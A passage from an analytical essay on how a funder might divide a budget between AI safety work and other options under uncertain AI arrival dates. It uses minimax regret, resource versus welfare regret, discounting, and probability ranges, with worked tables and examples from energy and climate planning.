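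For example, in 2015 Britain's electricity grid operator had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It priced unserved electricity at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt, and it considered five major scenarios and 14 minor variants. Zachary showed that two of the minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, were enough to produce the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 would not have affected this answer, as long as they became no more extreme than those two. To keep its recommendation independent, the operator had to leave out a scenario from the government's energy department, but this did not change the result.

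Those extreme scenarios caused no obvious problem in 2015. Zachary found that equal weights on the five major scenarios gave 47.7 gigawatts, and equal weights on all 19 gave 48.0. The answers agreed because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced and their regret curves had nearly the same shape. Still, Anderson and Zachary report that a government-appointed panel of experts was concerned in 2021 about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were.

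A funder has less reason to expect such agreement. If 2050 and 2090 are already in the table, adding 2070 changes nothing, because its payoffs are the average of theirs and, by the proof above, its regret can never exceed the larger of theirs. But replacing 2070 with 2100 in the original table changes the result. If AI arrives in 2100, A achieves 0 and L achieves 135, so A's worst regret is 135 against L's 80. An undivided budget then goes to L, and the AI share of a divided one falls from 57% to 80/215, or 37%.

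The AI shares below come from tables with one early and one late date.

| Early date | Late date 2050 | Late date 2070 | Late date 2090 | Late date 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 67% | 25% | 15% | 13% |
| 2030 | 89% | 57% | 42% | 37% |
| 2032 | 93% | 70% | 56% | 51% |

Moving the early date by four years raises the AI share from 25% to 70% when the late date is fixed at 2070. Moving the late date from 2050 to 2100 lowers the share from 89% to 37% when the early date is fixed at 2030. Kokotajlo's interval ends near 2050 and Ord's ends near 2126, so two funders who follow different forecasters could divide the same budget in nearly opposite ways. This example supports Anderson and Zachary's conclusion that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

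The dates that determine the split are those with the largest gaps between the options' payoffs, and these need not be the earliest and the latest. L's payoff is 60 for any arrival up to 2050, so the decisive early date is whichever one gives A the highest payoff. In the table with four dates, that is 2032 rather than 2028. The original table has no column near Ord's median, and if A's payoff for a 2038 arrival were above 140, adding that date would raise the AI share above 57%. Taylor and MacAskill advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, which suggests that A's payoff might well peak in the 2030s.

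Anderson and Zachary extended the result to n quantities, for which at most n + 1 scenarios decide the answer, so more dates can matter when there are more quantities to choose. The deciding scenarios must together prevent any small change from improving the best plan, just as it takes two barriers to hold a point in place on a line and three on a plane. A funder dividing money among A, L and the investment fund S chooses only two shares, since the third is whatever remains, so at most three dates decide the division.

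The limit doesn't cover projects that must be funded whole or not at all. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which the best choice is to fund nothing. Removing any one scenario changes the answer, each time to a different set of projects. A funder of such projects therefore has to check whether each intermediate date matters.

### Testing a plan against very many futures

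A funder could test its options against hundreds or thousands of futures instead of choosing a few dates. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method for this that RAND researchers developed. Analysts run a computer model of each proposed strategy across a very wide range of assumptions. They then look for the conditions under which each strategy fails, and use those conditions to define scenarios and design better strategies. The scenarios in RDM therefore come from the analysis, whereas a regret table needs them at the start.

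An early application compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies, both together and neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly clean technology would become cheaper and how much damage climate change would do. The researchers ran the four policies through 1,611 futures, all consistent with economic data from 1950 to 2000. Taxes alone did best when markets adopted new technology smoothly and climate damage was low, but only slightly better than the combination. In the other futures the combination did best, and taxes alone did much worse. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none.

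Applied to the funder's problem, the method would identify the conditions under which a proposed division goes badly wrong. Suppose the funder gives 57% to A and regards any regret above 50 as a failure. If A's payoff falls steadily between the late dates already given, the plan fails when AI arrives after about 2081. It also fails when AI arrives early and A's payoff would be above about 177. A board can more easily discuss whether those conditions are plausible than whether 2070 is the right column. The threshold of 50 is also a judgement, but it is stated openly.

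Analysts using RDM often choose the strategy that keeps regret below such a threshold in the widest range of futures. This prevents a single extreme date from determining the choice, but the result depends on which futures are sampled. If an analyst tests every year from 2028 to 2100, L has no regret in at least 51 of the 73 years, because it does better than A from 2050 onwards. If the analyst draws dates from Ord's distribution instead, half of them fall before 2038. The number of futures sampled from each period therefore acts much like a probability, and an analyst who spaces the dates evenly may not realise this.

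A Swiss energy study shows how the choice of regret measure matters when there are many scenarios. In *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 scenarios for a Switzerland with net-zero emissions in 2050 and compared ways of using its limited supply of wood waste, manure and other biomass. They measured regret in millions of Swiss francs a year.

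| Main use of biomass | Average regret | 90th percentile | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels and chemicals | 39 | 115 | 562 |
| Biomethane | 55 | 96 | 677 |
| Biofuel | 59 | 150 | 702 |
| Chemicals | 65 | 197 | 816 |
| Hydrogen | 186 | 351 | 593 |
| Present use, mainly heating | 3,206 | 4,215 | 5,310 |

Hydrogen has the second-lowest worst regret, but its average regret is nearly five times that of fuels and chemicals, so a planner who looked only at the worst of the 1,000 scenarios would think the two were close. Wiest and colleagues correlated regret with each uncertain input and found that hydrogen does badly mainly when there is little room to store carbon dioxide permanently. A funder could do the same with arrival dates, survival fractions and A's early payoff to find which estimate most deserves further research.

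The study also found that the present use of biomass was never the best choice. Even in its most favourable scenario, it cost 1,454 million francs a year more than the best strategy. Testing many futures is most convincing when it rules out an option like this, because the conclusion doesn't depend on how much weight each future gets. Such testing can't settle the choice between A and L this way, since each is clearly better at some plausible dates.

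Dent and colleagues think RDM differs less from ordinary scenario analysis than its advocates believe. They think its main benefit is efficiency, because analysts can discard weak options early without studying them in every scenario. They add that it can also uncover possibilities nobody had considered, but warn that it needs close cooperation between analysts and decision-makers. For a small foundation, a spreadsheet that varies the arrival date and two or three payoffs would probably capture most of the benefit.

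### Rules for choosing and reporting dates

The funder should settle the list of dates, like the menu, before anyone estimates payoffs, and should start from a published forecast. A simple rule is to cover everything between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a named forecast, after checking that the forecaster means the same event by "transformative AI" as the table does. This leaves less room to pick a convenient date, but the funder still has to choose a forecaster and decide how unlikely a date must be before it is left out. Minimax regret doesn't help with that second decision, because it treats a date with a 2% chance the same as one with a 40% chance.

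Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, recommend asking outside experts to help design scenarios, partly because planners tend to write ones they already know how to handle. They also cite five conditions for good scenarios: each should be plausible, clearly different from the others, internally consistent, relevant and a challenge to conventional views. Consistency matters most for a late column. A funder who enters payoffs for 2070 should describe the world they assume, including who else is funding AI safety by then and what has happened to the institution that L founded. Otherwise the payoffs may be based on today's conditions.

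Advice on the number of scenarios conflicts. Wheatcroft and colleagues note that planners are often told to use no more than three to five, to avoid confusion. Dent and colleagues thought four was quite inadequate for infrastructure whose effects last 40 years or more. They proposed studying a core set in detail and using a larger set of extreme scenarios only to test the conclusions. A funder can follow both recommendations by showing its board a table with a few dates and testing many more in the background. Extra dates add little burden when two options are competing, because most of them turn out not to matter.

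If the funder splits one side of the table, it should split the other to a similar degree, and it should state the weights behind any average. It should also identify the two or three dates that determine the result and spend most of its effort estimating their payoffs. In the example, the funder should estimate what A could achieve by 2032 before refining anything about 2050. Zachary warns that the decisive scenarios are often minor ones, which analysts may have specified with less care.

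Finally, the funder should report how the answer changes when each decisive date moves or drops out, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. If the table covers Ord's whole interval and A achieves nothing after 2100, the decisive dates in the example are 2032, where L has a regret of 140, and 2126, where A has a regret of 174. The AI share is then about 45%. If the table stops around 2050, where Kokotajlo's interval ends, the AI share is over 90%. The funder should report both figures, because a board that sees only one can't tell how much it depends on the forecast.

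## Counting regret in lost welfare or in lost resources

The regrets so far measure lost welfare, or the good left undone. A funder could instead measure lost resources, or how much less money the best option would have needed to do the same good as the option chosen. Using this measure leads to a different choice, even with the same payoffs, menu and dates.

### The part of the budget the best option could have saved

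Resource regret is the part of the budget that the funder could have saved by choosing the best option instead and doing the same amount of good.

If the whole budget goes to L and transformative AI arrives in 2030, L achieves 60 units. With constant returns, A could have achieved the same with 43% of the budget (60/140), so L's resource regret is the other 57%. If the whole budget goes to A and AI arrives in 2070, A achieves 30 units. L could have matched that with a third of the budget, so A's resource regret is 67%.

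| | Welfare regret, 2030 | Welfare regret, 2070 | Resource regret, 2030 | Resource regret, 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 0% | 67% |
| L | 80 | 0 | 57% | 0% |

Minimax welfare regret picks A, whose largest regret is 60, compared with 80 for L. Minimax resource regret picks L, whose largest regret is 57%, compared with 67% for A. If the funder can divide the budget, the same formula for the AI share gives 0.571 / (0.571 + 0.667), or 46%, with resource regrets, compared with 57% with welfare regrets. This split achieves 69% of the best payoff whichever date is right, so its resource regret is 31% in both scenarios.

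The funder might prefer to measure regret as the extra money the chosen option would have needed to match the best one. In 2030, L needs 140/60 = 2.33 budgets to match A, which is 133% extra. In 2070, A needs three budgets to match L, which is 200% extra. L therefore again has the smaller worst-case regret of the two. The best split again gives 46% to A, and it would need 44% more money to match the best option in either case.

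The two measures agree because each depends only on ρ, the ratio of the achieved payoff to the best payoff. The possible saving is 1 − ρ and the extra money needed is 1/ρ − 1. Both shrink as ρ grows, so the plan with the highest minimum ρ is best by both measures. They also agree on the square-root curve, where the saving is 1 − ρ² because half the payoff takes a quarter of the money. On that curve, the AI share is again about 46%, compared with 51% under welfare regret, and the resource regret is about 17%.

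Operations researchers call 1 − ρ relative regret and usually cite Kouvelis and Yu's *Robust Discrete Optimization and Its Applications* (1996), a book on hedging against the worst case when data are very uncertain. In a typical use, *The Minmax Relative Regret Median Problem on Networks* looks for the best location on a network when the weight of each node is unknown. It divides the opportunity loss by the best value possible in the scenario that occurs. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) traces the ratio's separate history in computer science to a 1992 paper by Richard Karp.

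### What the change of unit does

With constant returns, resource regret is welfare regret divided by the best payoff in the same scenario. This divides the 2030 regrets by 140 and the 2070 regrets by 90, so L's loss in the 2030 scenario is smaller relative to A's loss in the 2070 scenario than it is when regret is measured in welfare.

This treats both scenarios as if they had equal stakes. Multiplying the 2030 column by 90/140 makes the best payoff 90 in both columns. L's welfare regret in 2030 is then 51.4, while A's in 2070 is still 60. The ordinary rule therefore gives L, or an AI share of 46% if the money can be split.

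When the whole budget must go to one of two options and there are two possible arrival dates, minimax welfare regret leads to the same choice as treating the dates as equally likely. Minimax resource regret leads to the same choice as giving early arrival a probability of 90 / (90 + 140), or 39%. Switching from welfare to resources therefore has the same effect on the decision as moving 11 percentage points of probability from early to late arrival.

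Dividing by the best payoff also gives up a property that made regret attractive for a decision about AI, which is that adding the same amount to both payoffs leaves regret unchanged. Suppose the world gains 100 units in 2030 for reasons unrelated to the funder, and someone adds this gain to both payoffs, raising them to 240 and 160. L's welfare regret is still 80, but its relative regret drops from 57% to 33%, and the AI share drops from 46% to 33%. Percentages calculated from the total state of the world are therefore meaningless. As in the example, the funder must enter only the good that the budget itself does, so that a payoff of zero means the same result as giving nothing.

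The choice still depends on options that get no money. When the investment fund S is included, the worst resource regrets are 77% for A, 57% for L and 68% for S, so L is chosen. Without A, the worst regrets are 25% for S and 31% for L, so S is chosen.

### Ten times as much at stake in 2030

Someone who thinks early arrival will decide whether humanity survives might multiply every 2030 payoff by ten. A then yields 1,400 units in 2030 and L yields 600. L's welfare regret rises to 800 while A's stays at 60, so the AI share rises to 800/860, or 93%. L's resource regret is still 57%, because 800 is the same fraction of 1,400 as 80 is of 140.

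| Change to the illustrative payoffs | AI share, welfare regret | AI share, resource regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 46% |
| All 2030 payoffs multiplied by ten | 93% | 46% |
| All 2070 payoffs multiplied by ten | 12% | 46% |
| Only A's 2030 payoff multiplied by ten | 96% | 59% |

The last row may be closer to what such a person believes. If humanity's survival depends on AI safety work, that is a reason to raise A's early payoff, but it is hard to see why founding an unrelated institution would also become ten times as valuable. With payoffs of 1,400 and 60 in 2030, L's resource regret is 96%, and A is the better choice for the undivided budget under either unit. So resource regret stays the same when higher stakes scale both options equally, but changes if one option is claimed to have become much better than the other.

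The AI share responds only up to a limit, though, because resource regret can't exceed 100%. With A's late regret at 67%, the AI share can't exceed 1 / (1 + 0.667), or 60%. A funder who believed A's early payoff was a million times L's could still give L 40% of the money.

The factor of ten is a test value. The estimates of the future's value differ by less than a factor of two between arrival dates, so most of a tenfold difference would have to come from how much the budget can change.

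### Arguments for each unit

The funder ultimately cares about welfare. Suppose the stakes really are ten times higher in 2030 for both options. The 46% split then leaves 431 units of good undone if AI arrives in 2030 and 28 if it arrives in 2070, while the 93% split leaves 56 in each case. Choosing the 46% split risks losing an extra 375 units to save 28, which is a mistake if the payoffs are right. Dividing regret by the best payoff removes some of the weight that regret gives to scenarios where the choice matters most.

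Resource regret also counts a saved dollar equally whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2070, even though saved money is useful only if the funder can still spend it. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and money loses most of its value, the 57% that A would have saved is worth little, while the 67% that L would have saved in the 2070 world might still buy something.

Another weakness of resource regret is that a scenario with almost nothing at stake can determine the result. Suppose someone adds a date at which L achieves 1 unit and A achieves none. A's welfare regret is 1, which changes nothing, but its resource regret is 100%, which lowers the AI share from 46% to 36%.

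The main practical argument for resource regret is that it needs fewer estimates. The funder only has to judge that A does 2.3 times as much good as L if AI arrives early, and that L does three times as much as A if it arrives late. The funder doesn't have to compare a unit of good in the world of 2030 with one in the world of 2070, which probably takes more guesswork than anything else in the table. Money is also easier to audit, because the accounts show what the funder spent and a sceptical trustee can ask what another grantee would have charged for the same result. Finally, supporters of A can't get nearly the whole budget by raising their guess about how much is at stake in one scenario.

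If the funder has good evidence about the relative stakes, welfare regret seems the better unit because it uses that evidence. If the stakes are a guess that could be off by more than a factor of ten, the funder should at least see the results in both units.

Sometimes one plan does well on both measures. Anunrojwong and colleagues compared pricing rules for a seller who knows only a little about what buyers would pay. The rules were designed for the highest guaranteed revenue, the smallest worst-case regret or the best guaranteed ratio of revenue to the maximum possible. When the seller knows the average and the upper limit of buyers' valuations, the rule designed for regret can deliver as little as 44% of the best guaranteed ratio, while the rule designed for the ratio achieves at least 93% of the best possible performance on regret. A rule designed for all three criteria achieves at least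 92% on each. That figure drops to 58% when the seller knows only the limits of the valuations, so a good compromise isn't always available.

In the funder's original table, a compromise AI share of 52% comes close to minimizing both kinds of regret. Its worst welfare regret is 38.5 and its worst resource regret is 34.6%, each about 12% above its minimum. If the stakes in 2030 are ten times as large, the best compromise is an AI share of 87%, and both worst regrets are nearly twice their minimums. A funder in that position has to decide how much to trust the estimate of the stakes.

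### Money spent on work that the date made useless

Some boards will measure regret in a third way, as the share of money spent on work that the arrival date made useless. An option's full value is what it achieves when the arrival date does not reduce its benefits, which is 180 units for L and, in this example, 140 for A. If AI arrives in 2030, L achieves only 60 of its 180 units, so 67% of the money bought benefits that no longer count. If AI arrives in 2070, L wastes 50%. A wastes nothing in 2030, but in 2070 it achieves only 30 of its 140 units and wastes 79%. The worst figures are 67% for L and 79% for A, so this measure favours L.

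Holding cash does even better on this measure, because cash that the funder never spends can't go to useless work. It scores zero at every date and beats A, L and any mixture of them. Yet unspent cash does no good. Its welfare regret is 140 in 2030 and 90 in 2070, and its resource regret is 100% in both, so it comes last under either kind of regret.

Regret in Savage's sense compares an option with the best alternative in the same scenario, whereas wasted money compares it with itself in a different scenario. In 2070, for example, L loses half its value but has zero regret because no other available option would have done better.

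The opposite confusion is also possible. In *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty*, Kasperski and Zieliński give an example of two routes through a network that have the same maximum regret, although one has twice the maximum cost of the other. They warn people who only want to keep costs down to be careful with minimax regret. A foundation may well need to track failed spending for its trustees, but if it judges its staff by that figure, they will have good reason to hold cash or fund only quick programmes such as bednets.

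### Whose welfare counts

A payoff in welfare units depends on whose welfare the funder includes. L's benefits run from 2050 to 2130, and many of the people who will receive them are not yet born. A funder who counts only people alive today should lower L's payoffs in both columns. A's payoffs may fall too, because much of the value people see in preventing an AI catastrophe lies in the generations who would otherwise never exist. A funder who counts all those generations could multiply A's early payoff by far more than ten. The funder would then give almost everything to A under welfare regret, but only 60% under resource regret.

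Discounting raises a related question. Economists often use the Ramsey formula, which gives the discount rate for future consumption as

δ = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts welfare merely because it comes later, not the payoff ratio as before. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the payoffs are already in welfare units, the funder should apply only ρ, because the ηg term converts consumption into welfare and including it would make that conversion twice.

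Economists disagree widely about ρ. Nicholas Stern's 2006 analysis of climate policy used 0.1% a year, and William Nordhaus used 3% in 2007. The next table applies both rates to the illustrative payoffs, counting years from 2026 and assuming that all of A's good comes at the arrival date.

| Yearly discount | A, 2030 | A, 2070 | L, 2030 | L, 2070 | AI share, welfare regret | AI share, resource regret |
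|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 57% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 139.4 | 28.7 | 56.3 | 85.3 | 60% | 47% |
| 3% | 124.2 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 22.0 | 89% | 59% |

Stern's rate barely changes the nearly even split, but Nordhaus's rate shifts it heavily toward A. At 3%, everything in the 2070 scenario shrinks, so a mistake there loses little welfare. Measuring regret in resources removes most of this effect. A smaller effect remains because L's benefits come later than A's within each scenario. This assumption about timing favors A. If most of A's good consists of centuries of human survival after AI arrives, a 3% discount would reduce A's benefits much more than L's.

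### Minimax regret with an unknown discount rate

Climate economists have tried to handle such disagreements with minimax regret. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) proposed the rule for a planner who doesn't know which climate model is right. They compared six policies, each the best under one of six prominent models, and treated only the climate model as uncertain. In the sequel, *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) also treated the discount rate as uncertain.

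The sequel combines the six models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7% to give 42 possible states of the world. For the same emissions, warming is about 55% greater in the most sensitive model than in the least sensitive. The planner chooses among 43 policies, one optimal for each state and one that does nothing to cut emissions. A policy's regret in a given state is its extra cost, in emission cuts and climate damage, compared with the best policy for that state, as a percentage of discounted future world output. The figures below are for policies designed around one of the more sensitive models, from the Institut Pierre Simon Laplace in France.

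| Discount rate the policy assumes | Worst regret over all 42 states |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.505 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 3% | 0.919 |
| 5% | 2.854 |
| 7% | 5.128 |
| No emission cuts | 44.201 |

The 2% policy in this table has the smallest worst regret of all 43. DeCanio and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine combinations of assumptions about damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and a 2% policy had the smallest worst regret every time. In seven of the nine, peak warming stayed below 2°C even under the most sensitive model. They present this as a new reason to use a low discount rate.

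The result depends more on ethics than it may seem to, because the stakes are highest at low rates. Under mid-range assumptions, doing nothing has a regret of 38.5 if the right rate is 1% and 0.078 if it is 7%, a ratio of nearly 500. Every policy designed for a rate of 3% or more has its worst regret in a state where the right rate is 1%. Those states therefore affect the result much as multiplying the 2030 column by ten would.

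The published figures allow a rough test of how much the unit matters. Under the same mid-range assumptions, a policy designed for a 5% rate has a regret of 2.63% of discounted output if the right rate is 1%, and a policy designed for 1% has a regret of 0.29% if the right rate is 5%. Measured this way, the first mistake is about nine times as bad. However, the lowest possible cost is 3.51% of discounted output at the 1% rate and only 0.51% at the 5% rate. Dividing each regret by the lowest possible cost at the right rate gives 75% and 57%, so the first mistake is then only about 1.3 times as bad. Designing for the lower rate still gives the smaller regret, but by a much smaller margin.

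The choice of policy also depends on the range of discount rates considered. DeCanio and colleagues used 1% as a stand-in for zero because their model has no solution when the planner doesn't discount at all. If the range had gone down to 0.5%, the policy would probably have been based on a rate below 2%.

Other work on the same problem is mixed. Iverson (2013), in *Minimax regret discounting*, argues that minimax regret gives a "proportional response" because it balances the mistake of doing too little against that of doing too much. *A quantitative minimax regret approach to climate change* (2010) found that the rule leads to stricter climate targets than standard cost-benefit analysis when discount rates are relatively low and climate sensitivity and damage are high. The difference is much smaller if any of these conditions fails, so the choice of discount rate can still be vital.

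The 2% figure does not apply to the funder's table because it includes economic growth and aversion to inequality as well as pure time preference, and it applies to world output. Manski (2026) acknowledges in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* that measuring welfare by discounted world output ignores how welfare is distributed among people. A funder who used this measure would count a dollar for a poor family the same as a dollar for a rich one, which would badly undervalue much global health work.

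The method can also handle moral disagreement. A board whose trustees disagree about discounting, or about whether future people count, could give each combination of arrival date and moral view its own column. DeCanio and colleagues defend this use of the rule as a way to build consensus, much as Savage defended it for groups that cannot agree on probabilities. But the board must first decide how to compare a unit of regret under one view with a unit under another. If it adds up welfare as each trustee counts it, the trustee who includes all future generations will nearly always decide the result. Dividing each view's regrets by that view's best payoff gives the trustees a more equal say. The trustee who sees the highest stakes could reasonably object, though, that this ignores what they disagree about.

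## Whether to leave probabilities out

Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each arrival date is. The funder still has to use judgement to choose the menu, the dates and the unit of loss, so leaving out the probabilities is worthwhile only if it brings some real advantage.

### What a funder gains by leaving them out

The main advantage of leaving probabilities out is that people can agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to different amounts of hydrogen heating in British homes in 2040, which depend on government decisions, technology and public attitudes. A board that disagrees about AI timelines is in a similar position. The 57% split has a regret of 34.3 units in both scenarios, so its expected regret is 34.3 units whatever the probability of early arrival.

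Using a single probability can also lead to a firmer conclusion than anyone's knowledge justifies. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) imagine a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke one cupcake if the stairs are ten feet high and ten cupcakes if they are fifteen feet high. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten.

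| Payoff | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the delivery | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back for new cakes | 0 | 0 |
| Stop and count, then decide | 5,001 | −4,999 |

At even odds, counting has the highest expected payoff, by one unit. The robot should go back without counting if the chance of ten broken cakes is 51%, and continue without counting if it is 49%. Under minimax regret, the robot should count, because the worst regret from counting is 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the other options. Halpern and Leung argue that having no idea which height is right differs from believing that both are equally likely.

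Another advantage of leaving probabilities out is that nobody has to defend them. Anderson (2022), in *Energy system planning using minimax regret*, says that public planners need a clear procedure to avoid any suggestion of bias or favouritism. A trustee can check every subtraction in the funder's regret table and see which cell decided the result, though an expected payoff is just as easy to check if the probabilities are written at the top of the columns.

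Supporters of minimax regret also like that it gives little weight to scenarios in which the choice matters little. This is an advantage over maximin but not over expected value, where a gap of 5 units between A and L at some extra date would contribute at most 5 units to the difference in expected value.

### Expected regret and expected payoff

Suppose the funder does have a probability p_s for each scenario s. The expected regret of option a is

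Σ p_s R(a, s) = Σ p_s [max over b of u(b, s)] − Σ p_s u(a, s).

The first sum on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the smallest expected regret also has the largest expected payoff. At even odds, the first sum in the illustrative table is (140 + 90) / 2 = 115. A has an expected payoff of 85 and an expected regret of 30, while L has 75 and 40, so A is better by 10 on either measure.

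Once a funder has probabilities, then, comparing each option with the best alternative adds nothing to the decision. Minimax regret departs from expected value only because it looks at the largest regret in each row and ignores the rest. (The identity holds for welfare regret but not for resource regret.)

Savage, who proposed minimax regret in 1951, also supplied the best-known argument for using probabilities. His 1954 book sets out conditions for consistent preferences. For example, a person should be able to rank all acts from best to worst, and if two acts have the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had a probability for every state and maximised expected utility.

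The theorem does not determine which probabilities the funder should use. A trustee certain of 2030 and one certain of 2070 can both satisfy its conditions. The funder can also reject those conditions. Anderson and Zachary note that Savage's version needs infinitely many scenarios, and that some assumptions in later versions fit infrastructure planning less well. They still conclude that any rule without implied probabilities will break some condition that a reasonable person might want to keep.

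Anderson and Zachary prove that a continuous rule based on regret satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under some probabilities. Their lemma also covers regret measured from the average payoff instead of the best, but they could not prove it for median regret.

### Choices that no probability supports

Minimax regret can pick an option that is not best under any reasonable probability. When the options are A, L and the investment fund S, the rule gives an undivided budget to L. If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected payoffs are 30 + 110p for A, 90 − 30p for L and 130 − 85p for S, so L is not the best option at any value of p.

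| Probability of early arrival | A | L | S | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.0 | 84.0 | 113.0 | S |
| 43% | 77.1 | 77.1 | 93.6 | S |
| 51% | 86.4 | 74.6 | 86.4 | A or S |
| 73% | 110.0 | 68.2 | 68.2 | A |
| 90% | 129.0 | 63.0 | 53.5 | A |

L beats A only if p is below 43%, and it beats S only if p is above 73%. It is always at least 11.8 units behind the better of A and S.

L may still be a fair compromise for a divided board, but it conflicts with any beliefs a single funder might hold.

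Anderson and Zachary give their own example, with three decisions and three scenarios. The numbers are costs, which equal the regrets because the lowest cost in each scenario is zero.

| Cost | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret picks x. For x to have a lower expected cost than z, scenario 1 must have a probability of at least 75%. But then y, which costs nothing in scenario 1, has an expected cost of at most 1.25, while x costs at least 3. Tossing a coin between y and z would also beat x in every scenario, with average costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. People sometimes defend minimax regret as roughly the same as weighting every scenario equally, but here it picks an option that isn't the best under any set of probabilities.

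The problem does not arise when the funder can divide the budget and returns are constant or diminishing. Anderson and Zachary cite a theorem by Alexander Shapiro and Anton Kleywegt that in such cases the minimax choice is always best under some probabilities. On the square-root curve, for instance, a funder who gave early arrival a 44% chance would choose the same 51% split between A and L. With constant returns, the 57% split is best only if that chance is 3/7, and every other split then does equally well.

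These implied probabilities come from the payoffs, not from evidence about AI. If A achieved nothing in 2070, the implied probability with constant returns would rise from 43% to 53%, even with no new evidence about when AI will arrive.

### The probability at which the choice changes

The break-even probability is the probability of early arrival at which two options have equal expected payoff. For A and L,

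30 + 110p = 90 − 30p, which gives p = 60/140 = 3/7, or about 43%.

An undivided budget should go to A if the probability is above 43% and to L if it is below. The funder therefore only needs to judge which side of 43% the probability is on, which is a far easier question for a board than what the exact probability is. The 57% AI share is one minus the break-even probability of 43%, because both are calculated from the same two regrets, 60 and 80.

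The 43% threshold lies in the middle of current forecasts, so the choice depends on what "early" means. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and his median is 2038. If "early" means by 2031, his forecast favours L, by 84 units to 52. If it includes 2040, his probability is above 50%, which favours A. If his probability rises steadily between 2031 and 2038, the choice switches from L to A at a cut-off of about 2036. Kokotajlo gives the AI he describes a 63% chance of arriving before 2033, which favours A under almost any definition of "early", although that AI could exist some years before it transforms civilisation.

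Dent and colleagues warned Ofgem in 2020 that it may make no sense to give scenarios probabilities, because planners do not usually write them as a complete set of futures that exclude one another. The chance that transformative AI arrives in exactly 2030 or exactly 2070 is tiny, so the funder has to say which years each column stands for before using a probability.

The payoffs are a better guide than the calendar to whether 2040 counts as early or late. With the more detailed illustrative dates, A would achieve 200 units if AI arrives in 2032 and 50 if it arrives in 2050. If A's payoff falls steadily between those dates, it is about 133 in 2040. L's payoff is still 60, so A leads by 73, close to its lead of 80 in the 2030 column. On these numbers, a 2040 arrival clearly counts as early, and Ord's forecast favours A. But a funder who expects today's AI safety work to be obsolete by 2040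 would put that year in the late column.

### Bounding the probability

A funder who cannot defend a single probability may be able to defend a range. Halpern and Leung describe a rule for this case, minimax expected regret. The funder lists the probabilities it considers admissible, calculates each option's expected regret under each one, and picks the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. The rule gives the same answer as maximizing expected value if the list contains only one probability, and the same answer as ordinary minimax regret if it contains every probability from 0 to 100%.

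With an AI share of a and constant returns, the expected regret is

80p(1 − a) + 60(1 − p)a = 80p + (60 − 140p)a.

Every dollar moved to A raises the expected regret when p is below 3/7, because the bracket is then positive, and lowers it when p is above 3/7. The next table gives the largest expected regret for three ranges.

| Probability of early arrival | All to L | 57% to A | All to A | Best division |
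|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 35% | 28 | 34.3 | 54 | all to L |
| 20 to 50% | 40 | 34.3 | 48 | 57% to A |
| 45 to 70% | 56 | 34.3 | 33 | all to A |

If the range of probabilities includes 43%, the best AI share is 57%, however wide the range is. If the whole range lies above or below 43%, all the money goes to one option. The range can also reverse the choice of a funder who cannot divide the budget. With no limits on the probability, that funder chooses A. With a range of 20 to 50%, the funder chooses L, because its maximum expected regret is 40, compared with 48 for A.

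The allocation changes suddenly at break-even, where raising the top of the range from 42% to 44% moves more than half of the budget from L to A. But a funder who chooses wrongly there loses little, because at 44% the worst expected regret of giving everything to L is 35.2, less than one unit above that of the split. Diminishing returns also make the change more gradual. On the square-root curve, a range of 10 to 35% lowers the AI share from 51% to 43% instead of to zero.

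Halpern and Leung object to the sharp cutoffs of such ranges for another reason. Someone who admits 35% can hardly be sure that 36% is impossible. They propose giving each admitted probability a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying its expected regret by that weight. Suppose the funder gives full weight to probabilities of 10% and 35%, and a weight of 0.8 to 50%. The AI share a that minimizes the worst weighted regret solves 28 + 11a = 0.8 × (40 − 10a), which gives 21%. The funder must still justify the 0.8, which is probably no easier than justifying a probability.

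In Halpern and Leung's scheme, probabilities that made the observed events more likely gain weight over the others. After many observations from a stable process, such as repeated coin tosses, the rule approaches expected value maximization. Transformative AI arrives only once, so a funder can't expect the range of probabilities to narrow in the same way.

Even a loose range of probabilities helps when the options are A, L and S. For an undivided budget, minimax expected regret picks L only if the funder's range includes probabilities both above 73% and below about 31%. Almost anyone with a view on AI timelines would have a narrower range and would choose A or S.

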